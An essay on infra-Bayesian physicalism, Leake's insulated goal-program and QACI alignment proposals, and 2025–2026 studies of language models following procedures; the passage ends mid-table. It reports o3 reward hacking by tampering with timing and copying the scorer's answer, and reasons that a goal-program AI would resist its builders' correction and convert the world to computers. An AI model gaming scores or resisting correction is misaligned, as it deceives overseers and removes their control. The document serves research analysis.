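Suppose the agent begins with Knightian uncertainty about all seven possible outputs of the small program. It takes the shortcut of dividing a million by 6 and believes this gives the right answer, so the sheet it prints will show whatever the program outputs. If the output were 2, for example, the sheet would show 2. The set α is therefore {5}, and the program counts as running even though nobody carried out its million steps.

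The program also counts as running if the agent works out the answer without printing it, because the agent's memory is part of the physical world. If the builders instead give the agent a belief that contains only the output 5 from the start, α can't contain anything else, and the program counts as running even in an otherwise empty universe. The definition therefore seems to count a program as run whenever the agent knows its output, however the agent came to know it.

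An example in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* supports this reading. The computation 7 × 9 happens nowhere only if nobody enters it into a working calculator, does it mentally, or arranges 63 objects in seven rows of nine. Someone who lays 63 tiles this way runs no particular multiplication program. The conditions on a hypothesis also roughly require that if two programs are logically equivalent, the universe runs both or neither. The small program and "print 5" are logically equivalent, so a loss that depends only on the small program's output gives the agent an output goal.

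This definition excludes Putnam's rock. The rock warms in the sun the same way whatever the small program outputs, so it doesn't settle the output. The definition also excludes a slip of paper on which someone has typed a 5 by chance. Chalmers excluded the rock by asking what it would have done in a different state, whereas the test in IBP is what the world would have looked like if the program had given a different result. The watch with a dial passed Chalmers's test for programs whose states have no parts, and it also passes the IBP test if the agent's belief connects the watch's display to x by the right rule.

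A guess that is sometimes wrong can still count in part. Suppose the question is only whether the program's output is odd, and the agent's guess would be right 95% of the time whichever answer was correct. As in the lamp example, the distance is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the program that answers the question is running with a probability of at least 0.9.

An encrypted run also counts. With a fixed public key, an encrypted 5 is never the same string as an encrypted 2, so the final string would have been different if the program had output 2. The bridge transform sets no limit on how hard this difference may be to detect, so the run counts even though nobody without the private key can tell the two strings apart. By this definition, Taylor's encrypted mind would keep running after the private key was destroyed.

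### Naming the intermediate states

The obvious remedy is to include the intermediate states in the loss, as the Game of Life construction does. The physical world then has to settle the result of each step as well as the output, for example that 0 leads to 1 and 1 leads to 4.

If the state is x alone, going through the cycle once determines all six of these results. Repeating a step determines nothing new, because it runs the same program on the same input. If the state also includes the counter k, each of the million steps has a different input, so an agent that treats their results as separate unknowns has to determine every one.

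An agent that understands the program doesn't treat the million results as separate. It knows that each step adds 1 to k and changes x in the same way whatever k is, so the six results determine all the others. Kosoy and Appel prove that when some programs' outputs are functions of other programs' outputs, the agent can leave out the dependent ones, apply the bridge transform and fill them in afterwards. Once the world has settled the six results, the rest are settled too, so an agent that understands its program better has less of it left to run.

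The village has the same problem. Hashlife would compute two identical afternoons only once, and IBP implies that both have happened, because the second is the same computation on the same input. A recording of a correct run also passes if the agent believes that the recording would have been different had the results been different. Naming the states therefore gives the agent a goal about a complete table of results, much like the table that a succinct proof certifies, without requiring each state to cause the next.

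Whether a program is running also seems to depend on what the observer knows. An agent that knows the program's output must conclude that the program is running, but an agent that doesn't may conclude that it isn't. Kosoy and Appel reply that an agent is part of the universe, so once it has learned a result, its memory establishes that result, and anyone who knows this should agree that the computation is running. They call for a formal theory of such agreement but don't provide one. An agent's builders would need this theory, because without it the agent might count its goal as achieved based on knowledge they don't have.

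### Copies and reruns

A million runs of the same program on the same input have the same effect on an IBP agent's loss as one run. Kosoy told Filan that the number of copies isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, and two servers side by side probably do too. But a single computer might compute every byte twice to guard against errors, or have wires twice as thick, and there is no clear point at which two copies become one. Kosoy concludes that a program with a given input is either running or not, perhaps with some probability in between.

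This prevents an agent from inflating its score by dividing one process into endlessly many runs. The agent may still want a second computer as a backup. If two independent computers each have a 0.99 chance of completing the program, using both raises the chance of at least one complete run to 0.9999. But if the agent were certain of the first run, it would not spend resources on a second.

The loss doesn't depend on place or time either. If the agent believes that somebody in a distant galaxy will run its program anyway, it has nothing left to do. Somebody else is likely to run the small program, which any curious student might try, but very unlikely to run a detailed simulation of a particular village. Builders who want the program run here, or run a thousand times, have to write the place or the repetition into the computation. They could add a serial number to the input to make a thousand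 different programs. But an agent that sees that the serial number affects nothing can meet its goal for all thousand by running one.

Small alterations count only if they affect something specified in the loss. If a compiler changes how the small program calculates each step but not the results, an agent that knows the two versions are equivalent treats them as the same program. Changing the rule from 3x + 1 to 3x + 2 changes the intermediate results, so the altered version is a separate program, which the agent may value differently under the conservative transform. The definition is therefore good at detecting wrong results but may miss omitted computation.

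### What such an agent could learn

Kosoy and Appel define what an IBP agent should prefer, but they have not shown that any agent can learn enough to act on it. In machine learning, the usual guarantee is a regret bound, which limits how much worse a learner does than if it had known the truth from the start. Kosoy told Filan in 2022 that they had proved no such bound, though she expected simple ones to hold. For example, she expected that an agent that could find out which universe it was in by an experiment, at little loss, would do about as well as if it had always known. In 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still called the missing connection with learning theory the biggest hole in IBP.

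Kosoy has sketched how a learning theory might work. An agent can't in general learn physics by trial and error, because some mistakes are irreversible. It could learn facts about programs by running experiments on a trusted computer, but only if the theory ignores the experiments' side effects, including any direct effect on the agent's loss. An agent with a goal-program cares about that direct effect, because an experiment might be the run it wants, or a run of an altered version that its builders have forbidden. Removing monotonicity doesn't solve this problem. Kosoy thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can't learn with confidence that one isn't, which limits the guarantees that any version of the theory could offer.

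It is also unclear how to apply the definition to the real universe, whose physics is quantum. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* proposes a way, but calls the framework "still somewhat tentative". As Kosoy described the idea to Filan, every possible measurement in the universe has a result. Quantum theory fixes the probabilities for each measurement separately, and the agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the results are correlated. Under the liberal transform, the worst case is then the one in which the universe runs as few programs as possible.

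Recent progress has been on learning with sets of distributions. IBP would need this, but it doesn't by itself give a theory of physicalist agents. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves bounds for learners with imprecise beliefs. One of its models recommends a single action in each situation, makes some prediction about that action's results, and makes none about the results of any other action. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (May 2026) reports working agents that plan for the worst case over a set of models. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (October 2026) studies how much computation such learning takes when a learner repeatedly chooses among actions. The learner has to discover the right credal set and then do as well as that set guarantees in the worst case.

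None of these papers gives a regret bound for an agent whose loss depends on which programs the universe runs. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy lists her group's main topics as learning that exploits how complex things are built from simpler ones, agents that reason about their own thinking, and situations with several agents. Work on the second topic could help an IBP agent decide which computations are worth running, but there is still no proof that the agent would learn to run its goal-program.

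## The proposal to make running one program an AI's only goal: 2022 to 2026

Leake's 2022 proposal assumes an agent of this kind and addresses how its builders should use it. Leake divides building a safe AI into two tasks. The first is to build a very intelligent AI whose basic goal is to run the program it receives. The second is to write a program that creates something valuable when it runs. Leake called this an insulated goal-program. Because the AI's goal is to run the program unaltered, in principle none of its decisions can change what happens inside the program.

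### What the insulation is for

Many plans for controlling an AI rely on a judge, such as a person or a neural network, to score what the AI does. A capable AI may get a high score for a bad reason, as the reward-seeking agent did with its delusion box. A goal-program can contain a judge without giving the AI an incentive to exploit it. Suppose the program generates simulated villages, and a neural network that only roughly shares human values picks the best ones. As long as the program runs, the AI's utility is the same whichever villages the network picks, so the AI has no reason to mislead it. Simulated researchers inside the program would be safe from the AI's persuasion for the same reason. Leake hoped to give them as much time as they needed.

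The surest way to insulate a program is to make it deterministic and give it no input. Like the small program, it then has only one possible trace, which arithmetic determines before anyone builds the AI. The AI can choose only when and where the steps take place.

Leake would have preferred a program that also receives the state of the world before the AI changed it. The AI can't change the past, but it may have to supply the record of it. Suppose the village program starts from a survey of a real village and stops when the last villager dies. If the goal is to run the program on whatever the survey file contains, the AI can record an empty village and finish at once. The goal must instead refer to the village as it really was. The AI then has a reason to find out who lived there, just as Hibbard's agent had a reason to keep its observations accurate.

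Leake also thought that the arrangement would ease one difficulty of embedded agency, which is that an agent has to reason about a world larger than itself. The goal-program is smaller than the AI, so the AI can hold all of it in memory. The AI still has to reason about the world outside the program, where it has to find materials and energy for its computers.

### Turning the world into computers

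Leake expects the AI to destroy the physical world by converting everything it can reach, including the Earth, into computronium, which is matter arranged to do as much computing as possible. The AI's only goal is to run the program, so it has no reason to preserve forests or cities. It does have a reason to add hardware, which would let it run more of a very long program and provide backups for a short one.

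Leake accepts this on the condition that people, or at least their values, survive inside the program. One reason is the common worry that a careful laboratory may build a safe AI that does little, and six months later a careless company may build one that destroys the world. An AI that runs its goal-program no matter what would not give the careless company that chance. Leake also hoped that a program written for quantum computers could get more computation out of the universe and perhaps simulate the Earth again.

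One commenter on the proposal had never thought of this as a sacrifice. They had always assumed that humanity would turn the universe into computers and live in them, and had not considered that people might value the physical world apart from their own experience.

Leake later distinguished values about what the whole cosmos should be like from values about the kind of place one wants to live in. A goal-program could satisfy someone whose values are all about where they live, if they accept that a simulated successor is still them, but not someone who wants the actual Amazon forest to go on existing. Anyone who thinks an uploaded copy is a different person will conclude that the plan kills everybody. Another commenter objected that only the person concerned can judge how well a situation satisfies their values, and that a world in which some people decide this for everyone else is already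 lost.

### What the program might contain

Leake suggested several components for a goal-program. The most ambitious are uploaded people, whom Leake calls "ems". They could judge whether a situation satisfies human values, and uploaded AI researchers could continue their research inside the program. If nobody can scan brains well enough, or if running uploads carries too great a risk of terrible suffering, the program might have to use "elves" instead, Leake's name for software that roughly imitates some human values or skills. Both ems and elves would need shared workspaces, and a program meant as a permanent home would also need software to protect its inhabitants over very long periods.

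A simulation of the Earth could provide simulated researchers without brain scanning, or recover the whole population once there was a good place for them. It could also run an alternative history in which someone influenced AI researchers early on. A copy of much of the internet might help the program find the Earth among possible worlds, or reconstruct particular people.

A program search checks possible programs one by one for worlds, models or software that meet some criterion. An observer program shows part of a simulated world to an upload or an imitation, which can inspect it and possibly edit it. One of Leake's example plans would combine the two, with a group of elves examining worlds from a search forever, keeping the good ones and discarding the rest.

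Leake warned that such searches can find "demons", the AI safety literature's term for programs that pursue their own aims and exploit whoever uses them. A simulated world might contain intelligent beings who work out that someone is judging it. They could hide what is wrong with their world, or send the judge a message designed to manipulate it. Leake says a search that uses its results for anything must either make them completely safe first or skip the dangerous programs altogether. No general test can do this by examining a program's behaviour, because Rice's theorem applies here too.

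Even without demons, a search magnifies a judge's mistakes. Suppose one world in a billion is good, and the judge accepts every good world but also one bad world in a million. It will accept about a thousand bad worlds for each good one. The insulation that protects the judge from the AI outside doesn't prevent this, because the search inside still looks for whatever the judge approves.

Leake's other examples avoid an open-ended search for worlds. In one, simulated researchers have a long time to work out how to make AI safe. In another, elves use the copy of the internet to reconstruct human minds, which then take over the research. Leake also suggested adding a layer of overseers who could abort or change a plan.

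According to Leake, one advantage is that engineers can test many of the pieces separately and improve them in the usual way. For example, they could test a shared workspace by letting people use it for a month. But nobody can test the full program in advance, and a society of uploads that works well for a year may not keep working well for a million years.

### Why the AI might run other versions

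Leake's case for insulation assumes that the AI has no reason to run long stretches of altered versions of the program, because they would use computation without benefiting it. The AI values only the original, so it would not value altered versions for their own sake, but they could still be useful as tools.

Suppose the village program will take 100 units of energy, and its memory needs vary a great deal over the simulated century. The AI could first run a rough version for 1 unit and use the results to plan its hardware. If better planning saved 5 units, the rough version would be worth running. The AI might also run altered versions to test a faster compiler, or to find which hardware faults do the most damage. Some of these versions could contain people whose lives go badly. The main program would still be unaltered, but its writers would have no influence over what happened in the other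 versions.

A goal that also penalized running altered versions of the program would remove some of these uses, but the 2021 version of IBP can't express such a penalty because of monotonicity. The AI's builders would also have to decide how rough a forecast of the program may be before it counts as an altered run, because the AI could hardly plan if every prediction about the program counted.

### Programs that never end

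Several of Leake's examples are meant to continue forever, but "run this program" has no obvious meaning for a program that never ends. If only a complete trace has value, and the universe can support only finitely many steps, every action has an expected utility of 0, so the AI has no reason to start. If the AI thought there was a tiny chance that physics allows endless computation, it would base all its decisions on that chance.

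The builders could instead make each step worth the same amount. The AI would then take large risks for a chance at a longer run. For example, it would choose a 0.1% chance of running the village for a million years over a guaranteed hundred years, because the expected number of steps would be ten times as high.

Another possibility is to make later steps count for less. In a discussion of how to choose among infinitely many places in an endless computation, Leake favoured weighting each position by one over its square. The same rule could give the kth step of a goal-program a value of 6/(π²k²), so that all the steps together are worth 1. The first step would be worth about 0.61, and all the steps after the first million together would be worth less than a millionth. If a step is the firing of one simulated nerve cell, the AI would care almost entirely about the village's first moment.

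| What has value | What the AI would do with an endless village |
|---|---|
| Only the complete trace | Have no preference, or bet everything on endless physics |
| Every step equally | Accept a high risk of no run for a chance of a much longer one |
| The kth step in proportion to 1/k² | Protect the first moments and care little about later centuries |
| The first trillion years only | Have no reason to continue after that |

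A program that stops avoids the difficulty, but its writers have to decide in advance when its inhabitants' world will end. They could instead write the program to stop if the inhabitants vote for it, but then nobody could say beforehand whether it will ever stop.

### When the program is wrong

Suppose that a week after launch the builders find a mistake in the program that will make the simulated villagers permanently ill. They want to stop the AI and correct the program. The AI doesn't value the villagers' health, and the corrected program isn't the one it wants to run. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the builders will stop it, and it would otherwise be certain to complete the run, preventing the interruption raises its expected utility from 0.9 to 1.

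The AI may fully understand the mistake and know that its builders never intended it, yet have no reason to help them correct it. The feature that protects a good program from a careless company also protects a bad program from correction by its writers.

Any correction therefore has to come from inside the program. Leake's overseers could make corrections, because if the original program lets them change its plans, their changes are part of its trace and don't alter it. But someone has to write the rules that give the overseers this power, and the overseers may be mistaken, ill, or controlled by a demon. A program could also accept corrections from people outside it, but it would then take input from a world that the AI is rebuilding, and the AI could choose which messages arrive.

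### The exchange under the proposal

A commenter who saw the proposal as a form of indirect normativity said it had once been the form they preferred and, for a few years, a major reason they studied decision theory. They no longer thought it would work.

Their first reason was that nobody can write the program. The obvious ingredient is an uploaded person, but the commenter thought AI would probably surpass people before anyone could make an upload. And if developers did have a good imitation of a person, it would be better to let it consult copies of itself, which could consult further copies. Developers could then use the answers to guide an AI directly, without turning the world into computers.

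No one knows how to build an AI that wants to run a given program, or that would later adopt a goal the program produced, either. The critic also says it isn't clear what kind of thing a goal is, so the program's writers wouldn't know what form its answer should take.

The critic's last reason was that humanity may have no final goal of the kind a maximizer needs. People might reflect forever and produce only a series of rough substitutes, each reliable in a wider range of situations than the last. A strong maximizer given one of these substitutes would push the world into situations where the substitute is unreliable. The critic therefore wanted AI that optimizes mildly and stays within situations it can assess. The only existing method the critic knew of was quantilization, in which the AI chooses at random from the better part of a set of ordinary actions instead of searching for the best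 possible one.

Another commenter answered the claim that nobody knows how to build an AI that wants to run a program. They said that IBP already provides a method to a "0th approximation", because its loss function is about which programs should run. They added that IBP could also express the goal of following the program's output, but that this is unnecessary if the good outcome happens inside the program.

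The reply partly answers how to state the goal. IBP gives a mathematical meaning to "the universe runs this program", which the critic had left out of the objection. The builders would still have to name the village's intermediate states in the loss.

The reply does not explain how to give an AI this goal. Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* presents a decision theory, but an engineer who had written down the loss would still need either a practical algorithm that takes it as input and plans well, or a training process that reliably produces a system with that loss.

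Keeping the good outcome inside the program weakens the critic's point about final goals. The simulated people could reflect forever without having to agree on a utility function for the AI outside. But the program's writers would still have to choose the rules of the society in which those people reflected. The commenter who defended IBP also warned that the inhabitants might build a dangerous AI of their own and destroy their utopia. The commenter thought the writers could prevent this, assuming anyone could construct such a program at all. If the writers failed, the outer AI would keep running the program faithfully while the utopia was destroyed.

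### Asking what someone would have answered

By 2023 Leake's main proposal had become question-answer counterfactual intervals (QACI). In QACI, the AI's goal is to do whatever a certain person would recommend after thinking for a very long time, rather than to have a program run. The AI acts on its beliefs about what that recommendation would be.

In Leake's example, the AI starts by sending its user a large file of random data, called the question. The user thinks for a day and sends back a file called the answer, and until then the AI does nothing. Its goal then depends on what the user would have answered if the question had been different, for example a request for a utility function that represents human values. The random data is there to identify this particular person on this particular day. The AI starts to act only after that day is over, so it can't influence what the user would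 have said.

Suppose, for example, that the office computer received a file containing 0, applied the small program's rule a million times and returned 5. If the file had contained 1, the computer would have returned 2, because a million steps around the six-step cycle end in the same place as four, and four steps take 1 to 4, 6, 5 and 2. If the file had contained 3, the computer would have returned 3. The AI can work out both answers without restarting the computer.

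One day isn't enough to work out what humanity values, so the answer can be a piece of mathematics that refers to another question. The user might write down the first day's progress and ask what they would answer if they had received those notes that morning. That second answer can refer to a third, and so on. Leake points out that this part of the idea needs no AI and would have made sense to someone living before the industrial revolution. In effect, a person can send messages back to themselves on one fixed day, as often as they like. Each hypothetical day starts with the same person in the same condition, so only the file carries over. In a later version, the file holds a gigabyte.

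Leake allowed the AI either to simulate the user in great detail or to make rough guesses, depending on how much accuracy it could achieve. QACI is therefore an output goal, and any method of finding the answer is equally good. This removes the problem of getting an AI to go through a program's steps, but it also means that the user's long reflection may never happen. If it does happen in a detailed simulation, the simulated users may be people whose welfare matters. Leake hoped that an AI with the right goal would take this into account.

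### Finding one file in the universe

The AI still needs a precise definition of "the question" and of what it would mean to replace it. Leake and Julia Persson, who worked together at Orthogonal, supply most of the mathematics for these definitions in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

They start with all the universes that a computer could describe, and give more weight to those with simpler descriptions. To find the question in a state w of some universe, they look for two programs, which we can call f and g. The program f splits w into the file q and everything else, written τ, and g puts the two back together:

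f(w) = (q, τ) and g(q, τ) = w.

They replace the question with a different file q′ of the same length by keeping τ and computing g(q′, τ). This gives a state of the world in which the user's computer holds q′ and, ideally, nothing else has changed. They then follow this altered world forward in time and look for the user's answer.

The search for f has the same problem as Putnam's rock. If any mapping were acceptable, some f could extract the question from the temperature of a stone. Leake and Persson therefore give less weight to mappings that are complicated or slow to compute. Using a gigabyte of random data makes this penalty effective, because a mapping that reads the data from a stone has to contain nearly all of the eight billion bits itself, whereas one that reads a laptop's memory only has to describe where the laptop is and how it stores data. They also favour altered worlds that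 share as much of their past as possible with the original.

The proposal identifies the answer by a signature attached to it. The signature has to come from a calculation that the builders can do but the AI can't do by any method, so that no mapping can produce a false signed answer by itself. The suggested way to do this is to compute the signature on a quantum computer and restrict the AI to ordinary computers. This relies on another unproved assumption about computational hardness, and it may be hard to keep quantum computers away from an AI that can rebuild the world.

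The definition could also pick out the wrong person. Someone in one of the possible universes may be creating copies of the question to control what the AI does. Leake and Persson try to exclude these copies by choosing the states closest in time to others they have already located, using two more large collections of data. Leake agreed that a commenter was right to doubt that this would stop every such attack.

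### Acting before the answer is known

The AI begins with many hypotheses about what the user would eventually recommend. Leake explains that it should not pick the likeliest hypothesis and then follow it. If P(M) is the probability of hypothesis M, and U(M, A) is the score that the user's final answer would give to action A under that hypothesis, the AI should choose the action with the highest value of

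Σ P(M) · U(M, A), summed over all hypotheses M.

Suppose the AI is considering whether to drain a lake to cool its computers:

| Hypothesis about the user | Probability | Score for draining the lake | Score for leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't mind losing the lake | 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Would hate to lose the lake | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |

The more likely hypothesis favours draining the lake. But when the AI averages over both hypotheses, draining the lake scores 0.6 and leaving it scores 0.9, so the AI leaves it. Leake hoped this averaging would make an AI careful even before it had learned much about its user, because it could guess that a person probably dislikes destruction.

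Commenters doubted that an AI would make this guess early enough. One argued that getting an AI to do anything powerful without destroying the world is most of the problem, so a technique that could make an AI this careful would already have solved the problem. Another feared that the AI might never become sure enough to act. Leake acknowledged that the AI might make good guesses only eventually, and hoped there were ways to test its guesses before anyone let it act freely.

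The long chain of hypothetical days can also break. A user might have an accident on the way to lunch, or spill coffee on the keyboard and send nonsense. If this happens on one day in a million, a chain of a million days has only about a 37% chance of avoiding it. Leake suggested asking a thousand slightly different versions of the question at each stage and combining the answers, which would make independent accidents almost harmless. This wouldn't help if all thousand users adopted the same attractive but mistaken idea, and it might not help if somebody in one of the hypothetical worlds built a dangerous AI that took control of the answer. Leake had no solution to the AI problem except to hope that it wouldn't happen on the chosen day.

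Leake describes QACI as an attempt to define coherent extrapolated volition mathematically. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. QACI extrapolates the values of only one person or a small group. Leake thinks that is enough if they also want everyone else's values satisfied, which reduces much of the problem to finding someone wise whose values would survive the process. The outcome for everyone else would still depend on whom the builders chose.

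### Orthogonal's plan and its state in 2026

QACI became the leading candidate for the goal in Orthogonal's two-part plan, which was to write a goal entirely in mathematics and to design an AI that takes such a goal as input. Orthogonal's proposed test for the goal was whether a mathematical oracle with unlimited computing power would take desirable actions if given it. Designers would then look for an AI with limited computing power that came close enough to the oracle. They would also have to make sure that the AI's guesses were already good when they launched it.

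Orthogonal thought that the final system would need a new design with the goal built in from the start, rather than an existing model trained to behave better. It did expect existing AI to help with the research. It expected to fail in most possible futures, and perhaps to succeed in fewer than a tenth of them.

QACI takes the two tasks in much the same order as the insulated goal-program and leaves much the same gap between them. It gives more detail about what the AI should want, but it still relies on other work to supply an AI that can take a mathematical goal and pursue it. In the exchange about IBP, a precise loss function also left that part unsolved.

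Leake later mentioned a simplified version, QACI 2, which would identify the user as whoever is interacting with the AI's computer and would not need the random file. Leake thinks a further design, ESP, has superseded it. Leake still preferred to write such goals out in full by hand, arguing that people had barely tried to and that a superintelligent AI could interpret any informal definition in whatever way made its job easiest.

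In March 2026 Orthogonal's donation page still carried its launch text, *Orthogonal*. In it, Leake calls QACI the organisation's main agenda, expects significant progress within months to years, and plans to hire researchers and run a fellowship if funding allows. The page doesn't mention ESP, so it is weak evidence of what Orthogonal was doing by then. A lack of newer public work wouldn't show that the research had stopped, because Leake considers locked posts a reasonable default for publishing, to keep ideas that could speed up dangerous AI from spreading.

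## Whether trained models carry out a fixed procedure as given: 2025 and 2026

Nobody is known to have built an agent whose terminal goal is to run a program, but researchers have given many language models procedures to follow and checked what they did. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These experiments bear modestly on the critics' doubt that anyone can build an AI that wants a program run. A model may try to carry out a procedure and make mistakes, or it may instead produce something that takes less work. An agent with a trace goal could also make mistakes, but it would have no reason to substitute something easier.

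### Giving a model the algorithm

The best-known test of ability used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the third peg, and moves the n − 1 back on top of it. This takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, the fewest possible.

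Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, added this algorithm to the prompt of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens. The algorithm made almost no difference, and accuracy collapsed at about seven or eight disks with or without it. The first wrong move typically came after 40 or 50 of the 255 moves needed for eight disks, and after about 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

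The test measured whether the algorithm helped the models, but did not directly measure whether they followed it. The prompt offered the algorithm as a scratchpad, and the scoring program checked only that each move was legal and that the stack ended up on the third peg. A model could have received full marks by using another well-known rule, which moves the smallest disk on every other turn.

Critics suggested the models might already have memorized the Hanoi algorithm, in which case supplying it would add nothing. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers, and again saw no improvement. But the algorithm supplied for this puzzle is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. Carrying it out takes far more work than writing down the solution, so this result is weaker evidence that models can't follow simple steps.

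Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models were running out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit is enough for twelve disks but not thirteen. That can't explain a failure at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. He attributed it to the models stopping early on purpose. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. If so, the model failed because of its motive, since it could have continued. However, stopping early doesn't explain the wrong moves that Shojaee and colleagues found partway through the lists.

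Lawsen also pointed out that some cases of a third puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution. This mistake doesn't affect the test with the Hanoi algorithm. His most relevant result is that several models, when asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that letting models use tools would reveal nothing about their reasoning, much as a calculator would defeat the purpose of a calculus exam. That is a reasonable reply about reasoning, but the builders of a goal-program want the steps carried out, and a computer could run the short program and make all 32,767 moves.

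### How mistakes lead to more mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is

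H = ln s / ln p.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, or about 693 steps if it is 99.9% accurate. To have an even chance of completing the small program's million steps, it could average no more than one error in 1.4 million steps.

Real models did worse than the formula predicts, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers in the conversation with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the model was on turn 100. Larger models handled long conversations better, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. Earlier errors didn't reduce the accuracy of reasoning models, even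 when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do many more steps in a single reply. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. A sum is the same in any order, though, so a correct total doesn't show that the model computed each running total in sequence.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, and made separate calls to it for every move. Each call supplied a general strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. Since no call included the history, old mistakes couldn't make new ones more likely.

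The system repeatedly sampled answers for the same move until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any reply that was too long or in the wrong format, because both were signs of muddled reasoning. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

If a single reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), then the probability of getting all s moves right with a required lead of k votes is

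(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

With p = 0.999 and no voting, the chance of a perfect run is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁵. Requiring a lead of three votes raises it to about 99.9%. The formula assumes errors are independent, which wasn't entirely true. One move was so difficult for the model that the vote took 18 rounds to settle.

The small program would suit this method well, since each call would need only the rule and the pair ⟨x, k⟩. But the model would need ordinary software to pass each state to the next call and count the votes, and that software could calculate 3x + 1 itself using a tiny fraction of the computation.

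### Longer procedures in 2026

Splitting up a long procedure avoids the problem of length but doesn't make models better at long procedures. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 openly available models two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps, each of which used earlier results. The models' first answer was right 63% of the time for 5 steps and 20% for 95. Accuracy fell by more than 55 percentage points for some models, including the largest, Kimi-K2.5, which has 1.1 trillion parameters. Average accuracy fell by a further 24 points when steps could use results from up to seven steps back rather than only the latest ones.

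Many failures involved more than arithmetic errors. Models answered too early, gave no answer, or wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. An early answer could mean that the model lost its place or guessed, and the output alone doesn't show which. The models had no tools, and the test didn't include the leading commercial systems.

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) tested eight frontier models in October. A Prolog program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer answers a query by working backwards through the rules until it reaches facts. The models' accuracy fell towards chance when a proof needed more than ten steps. They increasingly answered that no proof existed, often claiming that a fact was missing when it was in the program. This task is harder than adding numbers in a given order because the model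 has to find the rule that applies next. These false claims also show that a model's written account of its steps isn't a reliable execution trace.

Training on real execution traces can greatly improve how faithfully a model follows a program. *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer* (2026) describes a network that learned to predict the next step of programs in a small language called MicroPy, and got every step right on programs it hadn't seen in training. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) builds on Code World Model, which learned from traces of more than 120 million Python functions and can reliably predict a program's execution line by line.

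One reason to train models to simulate code is to avoid running it. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) notes that some programs take up to nine hours to run, so a model that can work out what its code would do saves time. One could argue that the model has run the program if it writes out every state, but if it skips to the result, it has only predicted the output.

### Calling an interpreter

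These limits on ability need not matter to an agent that can use a computer. An interpreter, the software that executes a program's instructions, would run all million steps of the small program in about a second. An agent with a trace goal would use an interpreter if it knew how often it made mistakes.

*At the Limits of Computability* (2026) studies Turing machines, very simple imaginary computers, some of which run for an enormous number of steps. A language model looks for a shortcut, a rule that covers many steps at once, while a simulator carries out every step. The model picks a starting state, and the simulator runs the machine exactly until it stops, returns to a certain pattern or reaches a step limit. The model then uses the results to correct its guess at the rule.

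Running a program faithfully also requires the right interpreter. In the MicroPy study, Claude Opus 4.7 had access to the language's source code and wrote its own interpreter in Python, but it still didn't match the trained network's perfect score at reproducing the steps. An agent that wrote its own interpreter could likewise run a slightly different program from the one it was given.

### Asking for a faster program

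Once a model has a suitable interpreter, it matters more whether the model will use it when there is an easier way to get a good score. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports cases where models didn't do the work. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems, and "reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is set up or scored. In one case, METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program to do a calculation. Instead, o3 wrote code that interfered with the timing and found and returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated. The output was correct, and the program appeared almost infinitely fast.

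People who ask for a faster program usually don't mind if it takes different steps, but this code did no calculation of its own and would have been useless without the scorer's answer. When METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered no all ten times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, had almost no effect, and it still planned to exploit the scoring in most runs.

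The rate of reward hacking depended heavily on the task. METR found it in 0.7% of o3's runs on a broad set of software tasks, but in every run of one AI research task. One possible reason is that the research tasks let the model read the whole scoring function.

The closest 2026 counterpart is *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a set of 235 problems in which AI agents try to speed up calculations on graphics processors. Automatic checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common reasons were these:

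| What the submitted code did | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated with less precise numbers than the task required | 6.4% |
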